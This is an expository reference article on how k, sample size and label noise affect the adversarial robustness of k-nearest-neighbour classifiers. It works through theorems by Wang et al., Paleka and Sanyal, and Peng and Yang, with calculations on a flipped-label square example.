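# How k, sample size and data density affect the adversarial robustness of k-nearest-neighbour classifiers

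## Nearest-neighbour classification and how its robustness is measured

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) labels a new input by finding the k closest training points, which are examples whose class is known, and taking a majority vote of their labels. The simplest version, 1-NN, copies the label of the nearest point. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges proposed the method in 1951, and statisticians have studied its accuracy closely since the 1960s.

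The adversarial robustness of k-NN is a newer subject. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, such as a lightly defaced stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a yield sign. Most research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks, but k-NN is easier to reason about because its output depends only on k, the positions and labels of the training points, and the distance measure. Mathematicians can therefore prove when a small change to the input will flip the vote and when it cannot.

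### The vote and the attacker

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and n labelled training points, each a list of d numbers. k-NN outputs 1 if at least half of the k nearest training points have label 1, and 0 otherwise. An odd k rules out ties. Distance means straight-line distance.

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, including the training points, their labels and the value of k. The attacker cannot change the training data and can only shift a test input by a distance of at most r, the attack radius, before it reaches the classifier.

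This is a white-box attack. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) also describes black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and see the labels returned. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a guarantee against the white-box attack covers both.

### Label noise and the most accurate classifier possible

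Training points and test inputs come from the same distribution. A point at position x has label 1 with probability η(x), called the label probability. Where η(x) is 0 or 1, the position determines the label. Elsewhere there is label noise, which means that two points at the same position can have different labels, and no classifier can classify both correctly.

The Bayes classifier predicts 1 wherever η(x) is at least one half and 0 everywhere else, and no classifier has a lower error rate. Its error rate, the Bayes error, is the average over all inputs of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). Since η is unknown for real data, the Bayes classifier serves as a benchmark for methods that learn from a sample.

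In one example, points are spread uniformly over a square with sides of length 1. Points in the left half belong to class 0 and points in the right half to class 1, except that random noise flips each label independently with probability 0.1. This report calls the example the flipped-label square, and the figures for it were calculated for this report. Here η(x) is 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right. The Bayes classifier splits the square down the middle and has an accuracy of 0.90.

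### From robustness to astuteness

The robustness radius of a classifier at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. An attacker who can only move the input by less than this distance cannot change the label. In the flipped-label square, the Bayes classifier has a robustness radius of 0.2 at an input 0.2 from the centre line, and a radius close to zero right beside the line.

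Wang and colleagues define robustness at radius r as the share of inputs from the data distribution whose robustness radius is at least r. They don't require this radius at every point in space because, they note, only a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, can do that. Any classifier that uses both labels has a boundary, and points next to it have tiny radii. A constant classifier still gets a perfect robustness score at every r under their definition, even in the flipped-label square, where it gets half the labels wrong.

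Astuteness closes this loophole. At attack radius r, it is the share of labelled examples that the classifier labels correctly and with a robustness radius of at least r. At r = 0, astuteness equals accuracy. The constant classifier has an astuteness of 0.5 in the flipped-label square at every attack radius.

At r = 0.05, an attacker can change the Bayes classifier's prediction for any input within 0.05 of the centre line on either side, a strip that covers a tenth of the square. The classifier is robust on the other nine tenths, and it is correct there with probability 0.9 because the label flips do not depend on position. Its astuteness is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Label noise accounts for 0.10 of the missing 0.19, and correctly labelled inputs too close to the line account for the other 0.09.

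The same reasoning gives 0.9 × (1 − 2r) for any r up to one half. This falls below 0.5 once r exceeds about 0.22, and the constant classifier is then more astute. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, give a more extreme case, in which η crosses one half so often that every input has points within r where η is above one half and points where it is below. The Bayes classifier then has an astuteness of zero, while a constant classifier scores one half. The most accurate classifier is thus not always the most astute, and Yang and colleagues separately define the r-optimal classifier as the one with the highest astuteness at radius r. A proof that k-NN becomes as robust as the Bayes classifier guarantees robustness only where the Bayes classifier is itself robust, which in practice means that the classes meet in few places compared with r.

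Recent work often states the same quantities as errors. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study how far adversarial risk, which is one minus astuteness, exceeds the Bayes error. They prove that this excess is at most the sum of two terms and at least half that sum. The first term is the classifier's ordinary excess risk, the amount by which its error without an attacker exceeds the Bayes error. The second is its boundary susceptibility, the probability that an input lies within r of a place where the classifier changes its label, whether or not the classifier labels that input correctly. For the Bayes classifier in the flipped-label square, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.10, so the excess must lie between 0.05 and 0.10. It is exactly 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09. The split is useful because ordinary excess risk has long been studied,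 while boundary susceptibility depends only on where the classifier draws its boundaries and how much data lies near them.

All of these measures use one attack radius for every input. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) object to this in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*. A radius that suits a region where the classes are far apart is too large where they nearly touch, and shrinking it to suit those regions sacrifices robustness that was possible elsewhere. In the flipped-label square, an input at the far left edge could withstand a shift of almost 0.5, but astuteness at r = 0.05 does not measure any robustness beyond 0.05.

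### Finding the robustness radius of a trained classifier

For 1-NN, the training points divide space into Voronoi cells, each made up of the positions closer to its own training point than to any other. To flip the label, an attacker has to move the input into a cell whose training point has the other label, so the robustness radius is the distance to the nearest such cell.

An earlier shortcut searched only along the straight lines from the input to training points of the other class. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) shows that this can miss the smallest shift that changes the classification, because the closest part of a cell need not lie on the line to its training point. The correct calculation finds the point nearest to the input in each cell of the other class and keeps the shortest distance. Each cell has at most n − 1 flat faces, so finding its nearest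 point is a routine optimisation problem.

An exact search is much harder for larger k because each region corresponds to a set of k training points. Yang and colleagues note that the number of regions can grow like n to the power k, where n is the number of training points. A sample of 1,000 points contains about 8 trillion different sets of five. For k above 1, they therefore use an approximate attack that searches only the regions around the closest training points with a different label. Any change it finds does flip the prediction, but a smaller change may also do so.

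In their experiments, Wang and colleagues ran standard attacks and recorded how often the classifier still gave the right answer, rather than computing exact radii. A better attack might succeed where these failed, so this measure can overstate astuteness, but it cannot understate it as long as the attacks stay within r.

### What more data can fix

A classifier may be fragile because its training sample is too small, or because the method would stay fragile on that distribution with any amount of data. These cases need different remedies, and Wang and colleagues separate them by defining distributional and finite-sample robustness. Distributional robustness is the expected share of inputs with a robustness radius of at least r as the sample size n goes to infinity. Finite-sample robustness is what can be guaranteed at a particular n, with high probability over the draw of the training set.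 They compare the two to bias, the error that remains with unlimited data, and variance, the error that depends on which sample was drawn. They add the algorithm itself as a third source of fragility, since two methods can learn classifiers of different robustness from the same points.

Defining the infinite-data limit for k-NN requires specifying whether k stays fixed or grows as the sample size n grows. The classical theory of accuracy already treats these cases separately.

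As n increases, the training point nearest to a test input x moves closer to x, and its label behaves increasingly like a second, independent draw with the same label probability η(x). 1-NN errs when the two draws disagree, which happens with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)) in the limit. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that the error of 1-NN tends to the average of this quantity, and that the average is at most 2L(1 − L), where L is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. With unlimited data, the error of 1-NN is therefore at most twice the Bayes error. Their proof for Euclidean space required the data to have a density, with both the density and η continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two short proofs, one of them due to Charles Stone, that need no such conditions.

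In the flipped-label square, the limiting error of 1-NN is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so its accuracy tends to 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the Bayes classifier. Wang and colleagues give the limiting accuracy as exactly 1 − 2L(1 − L). This is correct for the square, where the noise rate is the same everywhere, but in general it is only a lower bound. If the left half had no noise and the right half had 20 per cent, the Bayes error would still be 0.10, but the accuracy of 1-NN would tend to 0.84.

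A somewhat larger fixed k closes most of the gap. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, give the limiting error for every odd k and prove that it never rises as k increases. In the flipped-label square, their formula gives a limiting accuracy of 0.878 for k = 3 and 0.893 for k = 5. Moving from an odd k to the next even k gains nothing if the nearest neighbour breaks ties, so 4-NN has the same limit as 3-NN.

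The gap closes completely only if k grows. Stone proved in 1977 that, for every distribution, the error of k-NN tends to the Bayes error if k goes to infinity while k/n goes to zero. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call the first condition precision, because a vote of many labels averages out the noise. They call the second locality, because the voting points must all end up close to the input. Setting k to the square root of n satisfies both conditions.

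Accuracy does not determine how robust k-NN is to attack, because it depends only on the vote at the test input, whereas an attacker can search every point within distance r of that input for one where the vote is wrong. With a fixed k and label noise, such points appear closer and closer to the input as the training set grows, even while accuracy stays reasonably high.

### How far away the neighbours are

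If k/n goes to zero as n grows, the neighbours eventually lie close to the input. Their distance at a given n depends on how dense the data are around the input, which the probability radius measures. For an input x and a share p between 0 and 1, the probability radius is the radius of the smallest ball around x that holds at least a share p of the data distribution. The k nearest of n training points lie in a ball that holds a share of roughly k/n, so *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2014) bases its analysis of accuracy on this radius.

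With 10,000 training points in the flipped-label square, the nearest neighbour of an input typically lies within about 0.006. For k = 100, the neighbours are 0.01 of the training points, and a disc of that area has a radius of 0.056. The vote therefore includes points slightly farther away than an attacker with r = 0.05 could move the input. In a corner of the square, only a quarter of the disc contains data, so the radius doubles to 0.11. In two dimensions, reducing the data density to a quarter also doubles the radius.

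A ball of this size matters most near the boundary between the classes. Far from the boundary, all 100 neighbours come from the same half. The share of correct labels among them averages 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so a wrong majority is practically impossible. At a distance of 0.01 from the boundary, about 39 per cent of the ball lies on the other side. The expected share of correct votes drops to 0.59, less than two standard deviations above one half, so the majority will sometimes be wrong. For this reason, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta measure how fast η changes per unit of probability instead of per unit of distance. A boundary that runs through sparse data affects fewer inputs, but the neighbours that vote there come from farther away.

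## Fixed k under label noise: robustness vanishes as data grow

When k is fixed and the labels are noisy, more training data makes k-NN easier to attack. In the limit, an attacker can change the prediction at almost any input with an arbitrarily small shift. Wang and colleagues proved this in July 2018 (Theorem 3.1). The proof covers every fixed k, so even 1,001-NN eventually loses its robustness, although this takes far more data than it does for 1-NN.

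### Premises and conclusion

The theorem concerns a single input x in a region where data occur. It assumes that the data distribution has a density near x, so probability there is spread over volume rather than concentrated on single points. It also assumes that the label probability η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so there is label noise at x, and that η is continuous near x, so nearby points have almost the same label probability. Under these assumptions, the robustness radius of k-NN at x tends to 0 as n grows, for any fixed k.

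More exactly, the radius at x tends to 0 in probability. For any distance ε > 0 and failure probability δ > 0, once the sample is large enough, the radius is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training set. The required sample size depends on x, k, ε and δ.

In the flipped-label square, the premises hold at every input except those exactly on the centre line, which have probability zero. For every r above 0, the expected share of inputs with a robustness radius of at least r therefore tends to 0 as the sample grows. In the limit, a classifier with fixed k has no distributional robustness in noisy regions, and its astuteness there also tends to 0.

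### The proof

The proof relies on finding two positions near x, one where all k nearest training points have label 1 and one where all k have label 0. k-NN gives these positions different labels, so at least one of them gets a different label from x. If both lie within ε of x, the robustness radius at x is at most ε.

Because η is continuous and η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, η stays between some a > 0 and 1 − a in a small region around x. In the flipped-label square, a is 0.1. For a single group of k training points in this region, the labels are independent once the positions are known. The chance that all k labels are 1 is therefore at least a to the power k, and so is the chance that all are 0. This lower bound may be tiny, but it does not depend on n.

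Each group has only a small chance of being unanimous for label 1, but the probability that none of m separate groups is unanimous is at most (1 − aᵏ)ᵐ, which shrinks towards 0 as m increases. The proof uses an m large enough to bring this probability below δ/3, for label 1 and likewise for label 0.

The last step is to find m groups that are the nearest neighbours of positions close to x. The density premise guarantees m disjoint balls with centres within ε of x, each with positive probability under the data distribution. The expected number of training points in each ball grows in proportion to n. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a count strays from its expected value, then shows that for large n every ball contains at least k training points, with probability at least 1 − δ/3. In that case, the k nearest neighbours of each centre lie inside its ball, so no two centres share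 a neighbour and their votes are independent. The three failure probabilities add up to at most δ.

The noise level and k determine m, which determines how small the balls are and hence how large n must be. If k grew with n, a unanimous group would become ever less likely, and the proof would need an increasing number of balls. A growing k can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion, but Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later showed that it has to grow faster than log n.

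The proof concerns only the limit and requires far more data than necessary. Take 5-NN in the flipped-label square with ε and δ both equal to 0.05. The probability that all five labels in a group are wrong is 1 in 100,000, so the proof needs about 410,000 balls, and its inequalities then require roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ training points. But an attacker needs only three of the five labels to be wrong, which is more than 800 times as likely.

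### Dropping a premise

The theorem does not hold without label noise. If the square had no flipped labels, every training point in the right half would have label 1, and every vote well inside that half would be correct at any sample size. Wang and colleagues prove that a fixed k is robust in such cases, provided the noise-free region extends far enough around the input. Noise at x matters less than noise nearby. Suppose inputs lie on a line between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x. At x = 1, η is exactly 1, so the theorem's premise fails there, but points arbitrarily close to 1 can still have label 0. With enough data, an attacker starting at x = 1 can still find a wrong vote as close as desired.

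The density assumption is stronger than necessary. Wang and colleagues note that the same result holds for data on a smooth lower-dimensional surface, such as a curve in the plane, though the proof is longer. The argument only requires that any number of disjoint balls, each with positive probability, can fit near x.

When data are concentrated on isolated points, an attacker starting at one of them cannot change the neighbours with a small move. Suppose half the data sit at position 0 on a line, with η = 0.1, and the other half at position 1, with η = 0.9. Many training points share each position, so a fixed rule, such as taking the earliest ones first, has to decide which k of them vote. Every input closer to 0 than to 1 gets the same k neighbours and so the same label. If the two positions end up with different labels, an attacker who starts at 0 has to travel a distance of 0.5, however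 large the sample is. Label noise can still make the 5-NN prediction at 0 wrong, with probability 0.0086, but it cannot shorten this distance.

Continuity rules out cases in which the noise exists only at x. If η were 0.5 at x and 1 everywhere around it, all the nearby training labels would be 1, because a training point lands exactly on x with probability zero, and k-NN would be robust at x. The proof also covers milder jumps, since it only requires η to stay well away from 0 and 1 near x. This holds on the centre line of the flipped-label square, where η jumps from 0.1 to 0.9.

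### How fast the failure comes in the flipped-label square

A rough calculation made for this reference shows how the failure starts. For an input in the right half of the square, far from the edges and the centre line, each nearby training label is wrong with probability 0.1. The chance that most of a group of k labels are wrong is then 0.1 for k = 1, 0.028 for k = 3 and 0.0086 for k = 5.

An attacker with r = 0.05 can reach any point in a disc of area 0.00785. The disc contains about 79 training points at n = 10,000, about 785 at n = 100,000 and about 7,850 at n = 1,000,000. For 5-NN, these points form about 15, 157 and 1,570 separate groups of five. If each group votes independently, the chance that at least one votes wrongly rises from about 12 per cent to 74 per cent to almost 100 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other values of k, and the accuracy each approaches with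 unlimited data.

| k | Chance that one vote is wrong | Limiting accuracy | Wrong vote within 0.05, n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.820 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.878 | 52% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.893 | 12% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.899 | under 1% | 7% | 54% |

For k above 1 these percentages are too low, probably by a wide margin at the smaller sample sizes, because an attacker can also use overlapping groups of neighbours. Moving the input slightly swaps one neighbour for another and produces a new vote. In the plane there are about nine different sets of five nearest neighbours for every training point, so the disc at n = 10,000 offers around 700 sets to try instead of 15. These sets overlap heavily, so their votes are far from independent, but the chance that at least one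 vote is wrong is still much higher than the table suggests. The 1-NN percentages are not too low, because each group is a single point and the attacker only has to reach one of the roughly eight wrong labels in the disc.

Each increase of k by two cuts the chance of a wrong vote to roughly a third, but a sample somewhat more than three times as large provides enough extra groups to cancel that gain. A larger fixed k therefore only delays the loss of robustness as n grows, and a test at one sample size is a poor guide to robustness at another. For example, 9-NN looks far more robust at n = 10,000 than at n = 1,000,000.

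This hardly shows in accuracy. Going from k = 5 to k = 9 cuts the chance of a wrong vote almost tenfold but raises the limiting accuracy by only 0.6 of a percentage point, so someone who picks k by held-out accuracy would barely notice the difference.

### High accuracy with no robustness

With unlimited data, 5-NN in the flipped-label square is almost as accurate as the Bayes classifier, but its astuteness is 0 at every attack radius above 0. The constant classifier does better under attack, with an astuteness of 0.5.

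The same wrong votes affect accuracy and robustness differently. They occur in small pockets of space where the majority of neighbours disagrees with the Bayes classifier. Accuracy depends on the total area of these pockets, which for 5-NN is about 0.86 per cent of the square at any large n, while robustness depends on the distance from an input to the nearest pocket. If n rises a hundredfold, there are about a hundred times as many pockets, each with about a hundredth of the area, so the total area stays the same but the gaps between pockets shrink to a tenth.

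For 1-NN, the pockets are the Voronoi cells of the mislabelled training points. There are about n/10 of these cells, with an average area of 1/n, so they cover a tenth of the square. Half of all inputs lie within 0.015 of a mislabelled point at n = 10,000, and within 0.0015 at n = 1,000,000. An attacker can simply move the input onto the nearest training point with the other label.

The bounds by Zhang and colleagues have separate terms for ordinary excess risk and boundary susceptibility. For 5-NN in the square, ordinary excess risk tends to only 0.007, while boundary susceptibility tends to 1 because every input ends up close to a place where the label changes. Zhang and colleagues also give an exact version, which replaces boundary susceptibility with the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but an attacker can flip. This share tends to 0.893, the limiting accuracy of 5-NN,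 and adding 0.007 gives a total excess of 0.90. Nearly all of this excess comes from the location of the classifier's boundaries, which ordinary accuracy does not measure.

Random noise is a weak test for the same reason. A single random shift of up to 0.05 puts an input into one of 5-NN's pockets less than 1 per cent of the time, so a tester who tries one shift per input would conclude that the classifier is very stable. At n = 1,000,000, one who tries 350 random shifts per input would find a wrong vote for about 95 per cent of the inputs. A white-box attacker can compute where the pockets are.

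*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) studies a more extreme case, a weighted form of k-NN in which the weight of a neighbour's vote grows without limit as its distance approaches zero. At a training point, that point's own label determines the prediction, so the classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Its error still tends to the Bayes error if k grows at a suitable rate with the sample size. The share of the data distribution in pockets around wrong labels then shrinks to zero, whereas for 5-NN it stays constant.

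Yet every input is still close to one of these pockets. Belkin and colleagues prove this for any classifier that fits all its training labels and whose error tends to the Bayes error, as long as the data fill a bounded region with label noise throughout. Their proof covers the region with a finite number of small balls. With enough data, every ball has a training point with a wrong label in or near it, so every position in the region has a misclassified position close by. As the data grow, random sampling becomes less likely to find these positions, but a targeted search still can. Belkin and colleagues note that neural networks also withstand random noise but not attacks that optimise the shift.

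They conjecture that such fragility may be a general weakness of classifiers that fit their training data exactly. Theorem 3.1 shows that a classifier can also be fragile without fitting exactly. 5-NN regularly outvotes an isolated wrong label, so it does not fit all its training data, but its robustness still vanishes because, with enough points, a few wrong labels fall close together somewhere near every input. The weighted classifier shows that a growing k does not ensure robustness if one very close neighbour can outweigh all the others.

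### The same effect when predicting numbers

More data can also hurt in regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, analyse estimators that fit noisy training values exactly or almost exactly, such as 1-NN regression, which copies the value of the nearest training point. An attacker may move the input by up to r, and the loss is the squared difference between the resulting prediction and the true average value at the original input.

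In Peng and Yang's theorem, the number of training points within the attacker's reach is proportional to nr^d. Once nr^d exceeds a certain multiple of log n, even the best estimator of this kind has a worst-case loss that grows with log(nr^d). The noise in their model is normally distributed and therefore unbounded, so the largest error within reach tends to grow with the number of points there. They call the growth in loss the "curse of sample size". It disappears if the estimator may miss its training values by a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n), because it can then ignore most of the noise.

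Their simulations use one input dimension. With r = 0.1 and one of the test functions, the median loss of an estimator that fits the data exactly rose from 1.233 with 80 points to 2.246 with 300, while the loss of an ordinary smoothing estimator fell from 0.191 to 0.121. For 1-NN on another test function, with 80 points, a shift of up to 0.05 increased the loss from 0.534 to 0.959. The parallel with classification is closest for 1-NN, because a larger fixed k averages away part of the noise.

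For classification, Theorem 3.1 does not specify how much data and how many wrong labels are needed to break robustness. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) derives a sample size sufficient to break it for every classifier that fits all its training labels, including 1-NN.

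## How few wrong labels are enough at a finite sample size

A classifier that fits all its training labels also fits the wrong ones, so an attacker only has to move an input to a mislabelled training point to cause an error. 1-NN is the simplest such classifier. For an input well inside one class, the robustness radius of 1-NN is at most the distance to the nearest mislabelled training point.

### The distance to the nearest wrong label

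In the flipped-label square, a disc of radius s around an input contains 0.1nπs² flipped labels on average, if the disc lies inside the square. It contains none with probability e^(−0.1nπs²). The average distance from the input to the nearest flipped label is therefore 1/(2√(0.1n)), which is 0.016 at n = 10,000 and 0.0016 at n = 1,000,000.

The noise rate, the share of flipped labels, appears in this formula only multiplied by n. The table gives the average distance for three noise rates, ignoring the edges of the square.

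| Noise rate | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0016 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.016 |

Correcting nine tenths of the wrong labels and then collecting ten times as much data makes the classifier more accurate, but the distance an attacker must move an input to change its predicted class stays the same.

In d dimensions, the share of the data in a small ball is roughly proportional to the ball's radius to the power d. A ball around an input contains about one wrong label when the noise rate times the sample size n times this share equals 1, so the distance to the nearest wrong label scales as (noise rate × n)^(−1/d). This distance shrinks more slowly with n when d is larger. Local density has the same effect as sample size, so the nearest wrong label is farther away where the data are sparse.

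An attacker on 1-NN only has to move an input into the mislabelled point's Voronoi cell, which begins about halfway between that point and its neighbours. At n = 10,000, the median distance to a flipped label is 0.015, but a shift of roughly 0.01 changes the prediction for half of the correctly classified inputs. Other classifiers that fit every label can have smaller regions of error around mislabelled points. Belkin and colleagues analyse one that divides space into triangles with training points at the corners and interpolates the labels inside each. If one corner of a triangle has a wrong label, this method misclassifies a quarter of the triangle, whereas 1-NN misclassifies a third of an equilateral one. Smaller regions of error improve accuracy, but even a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled points would raise the median radius in the square from about 0.01 to no more than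 0.015.

### A sample size that is enough for any distribution

Belkin and colleagues proved that, as the training set grows, every input eventually has a misclassified point nearby, but their theorem doesn't give the sample size needed. Paleka and Sanyal derive one, assuming that each point has one true class, that random noise flips each training label independently at a fixed rate, and that the data lie in a bounded region. Their result otherwise holds for any data distribution and for every classifier that fits all its training labels.

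They define adversarial risk as the share of inputs that have at least one point within distance r to which the classifier gives a label other than the input's true class. This differs slightly from one minus astuteness, which compares predictions with a noisy test label instead of the true class.

How large a sample is enough depends on the covering number N, the smallest number of balls of radius r/2 that cover the region. If n is at least (8N / noise rate) × log(2N/δ), the adversarial risk is at least one quarter, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set.

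The proof starts with a class that makes up at least half of the data. With high probability, at least a quarter of the training points belong to it. The proof discards any of the N balls that holds less than 1/(2N) of this class, which removes at most half of the class in total. The sample is large enough for each remaining ball to contain a flipped label, except with probability δ/(2N), so with high probability they all do. Two points in the same ball are at most r apart, so an attacker can move any input in these balls onto a wrong label. The remaining balls hold at least half of a class that makes up at least half of the data, which gives the figure of one quarter.

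For the flipped-label square with r = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, N is about 650 and the theorem requires about 500,000 training points. A direct calculation for this reference shows that about 380 points are enough to put a quarter of the inputs within 0.05 of a flipped label. The theorem's figure is over a thousand times larger because it covers the least favourable distribution and requires every remaining ball to contain a wrong label.

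*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), which Sanyal co-wrote, proves an earlier theorem under stronger assumptions. The theorem requires balls of radius r/2 that each hold a minimum share of the data and contain only one true class. Once the sample is large enough, the adversarial risk is at least the total share of the data in these balls. Paleka and Sanyal doubt that such balls exist in real image collections. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they find that images of different classes are not much farther apart than images of the same class.

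The square does contain such balls, and the earlier theorem gives the stronger guarantee there. About 800 discs cover 98 per cent of the square without crossing the centre line, so the theorem guarantees an adversarial risk of at least 0.98 with roughly 80,000 training points. By the direct calculation, about 5,400 points are enough for 98 per cent of inputs to lie within 0.05 of a flipped label. Paleka and Sanyal's theorem applies much more widely, but its guarantee is weaker when the classes are neatly arranged.

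The full theorem also allows for data of uneven density. For any bounded part of the space, it guarantees an adversarial risk of at least a quarter of the share of the data in that part. Suppose a fifth of the data lie in a small cube that a single ball of radius r/2 covers, with distance measured as the largest change in any coordinate. With 10 per cent noise and δ = 0.05, about 1,500 training points then guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 0.05, whatever the number of dimensions and however thinly the remaining data are spread. As the training set grows, dense regions therefore lose their robustness before sparse ones.

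### Why neural networks fail sooner

The covering number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so for images with hundreds of pixels the theorem may require more training examples than anyone could collect. Yet *How benign is benign overfitting?* reports experiments in which image classifiers' adversarial error rises steeply with random label noise, including on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 50,000 training images.

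Paleka and Sanyal use the scaling law to check whether the distance to wrong labels could explain these results. For one network trained on CIFAR-10 with 70 per cent of the labels noisy, an attack radius of 0.001 produced 80 per cent adversarial error. With 10 per cent noise, the same error required a radius of about 0.004. Under the scaling law, a fourfold increase in radius from a sevenfold drop in noise would mean that the data have fewer than two dimensions, which is implausible for photographs. If distance alone determined robustness, the noise rate would matter far less in high-dimensional data, so something in the way networks fit wrong labels must also reduce robustness.

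No theorem that covers every classifier and every distribution can close this gap. Paleka and Sanyal prove this using 1.01^d training points from data distributed uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions. A classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled training points fits every training label, but its adversarial risk tends to zero as d grows because hardly any inputs lie close to a training point.

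They then give an example in which the shape of the pockets matters. The data lie on a line in a plane, and the classifier's pocket around each wrong label is narrow on the line but widens just off it, like a T. An attacker can move any input beneath the crossbar straight up into the pocket. A sample of the order of 1/(noise rate) points is then enough to make a constant share of inputs vulnerable. If the pockets are instead isolated points on the line, the vulnerable share shrinks as r does. Paleka and Sanyal found similar shapes in small neural networks trained on 50 three-dimensional points with a tenth of the labels flipped. A shift of 0.04 in the direction in which the data barely varied could change the prediction for nearly every input.

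1-NN does not have this weakness, because the Voronoi cells of points on a straight line are parallel strips perpendicular to it. Moving off the line therefore brings the attacker no closer to a wrong label. This makes the networks' results a poor guide to how much noise 1-NN can tolerate on the same data.

### How close a fit does the damage

In Peng and Yang's regression theory, fitting noisy values exactly need not slow the rate at which the ordinary loss shrinks as data accumulate. Under attack, however, an exact fit adds a term to the loss. For n training points in d dimensions and an attack of radius r, this term is proportional to nr^d as long as nr^d is small, and so to the expected number of training points within the attack radius.

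With two input dimensions and a true function of bounded slope, an attack of radius r starts to dominate the loss of the best smoothing estimator once r exceeds n^(−1/4), if constants are ignored. At n = 10,000, this threshold is 0.1. For the best estimator that fits the data exactly, the threshold is n^(−3/4), or 0.001, and beyond n^(−1/2), or 0.01, its loss no longer tends to zero. Allowing a small gap between the estimator and its training values hardly helps. In d input dimensions, if the permitted gap grows more slowly than √(log n), the worst-case loss still falls more slowly than any power of n for attack radii of at least n^(−1/d).

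*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that the adversarial risk of particular estimators that fit noisy data can grow without limit, even when the true function is robust and the estimators' ordinary predictions are good. Peng and Yang's lower bounds cover every estimator that fits the data closely, so a better interpolation method cannot avoid the loss of robustness.

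Peng and Yang also trained a neural network on 300 cars to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, its median ordinary error rose by 14 per cent, from 0.595 to 0.681. Its median error under an attack with r = 0.1, with both inputs scaled from 0 to 1, rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The error under attack was lowest after 20 passes and the ordinary error after 30, so stopping at the lowest ordinary error was too late for the best robustness.

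Training a network to resist attacks seems to keep it from fitting some mislabelled training examples, according to *How benign is benign overfitting?*. 1-NN fits them all unless someone removes or relabels training points, or raises k.

### Random, planted and clustered errors

So far the wrong labels have been spread at random. A poisoner, who tampers with the training data, could instead choose where to put them. Paleka and Sanyal compare the two cases by counting the inputs within a given distance of a wrong label. They prove that randomly placed wrong labels are within range of at least half as many inputs as optimally placed ones, provided that in the random case the test-time attacker has twice the radius and the training set is larger by a factor that grows with log n.

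In the flipped-label square, the difference between careful and random placement is smaller than this theorem allows. A poisoner needs about 170 evenly spaced wrong labels to put every input within 0.05 of one. The same number of random flips puts 72 per cent of inputs within that distance, and reaching 99 per cent takes about 650 flips, roughly four times as many.

Human errors are rarely spread so evenly, and the same number of wrong labels can do much less harm when they are clustered. In an example by Paleka and Sanyal, half of the data lie on a few short segments of a line and the other half on far more segments. The true class is the same everywhere. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, every classifier that fits the labels has an adversarial risk of at least one eighth once the sample is large enough to fill the dense segments. If the same expected number of errors all fall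 in the sparse half, some classifier fits every label with a risk close to zero, because each error affects only the few inputs on its own segment.

1-NN benefits less than this best classifier. Most of the sparse segments contain no training point, so 1-NN gives inputs there a label from another segment. If a tenth of all labels are wrong and all the errors are in the sparse half, 1-NN mislabels a fifth of that half, or about 10 per cent of all inputs, even without an attacker. If the errors are spread over both halves, an attacker could also flip the predicted labels of almost all inputs in the dense half, raising the total to about 55 per cent of all inputs. These figures, calculated for this reference, assume far more sparse segments than training points.

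Paleka and Sanyal tested the effect of human labelling errors using the labels from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), for which people relabelled the CIFAR images. In CIFAR-10, about 9 per cent of the labels were wrong after a majority vote among three annotators per image. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, about 40 per cent of the human labels were wrong. They trained networks until they fitted all the labels, and compared them with networks trained on random errors at the same rates. Random errors reduced robustness more on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

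The mislabelled images also tended to be atypical. Paleka and Sanyal measured how much worse a network does on an image when its training set omits that image, and the average drop was larger for images people had mislabelled. This fits their explanation that human labelling errors are concentrated in sparse regions. However, the experiment used neural networks, and the effect on 1-NN could be smaller for the reason the segments illustrate.

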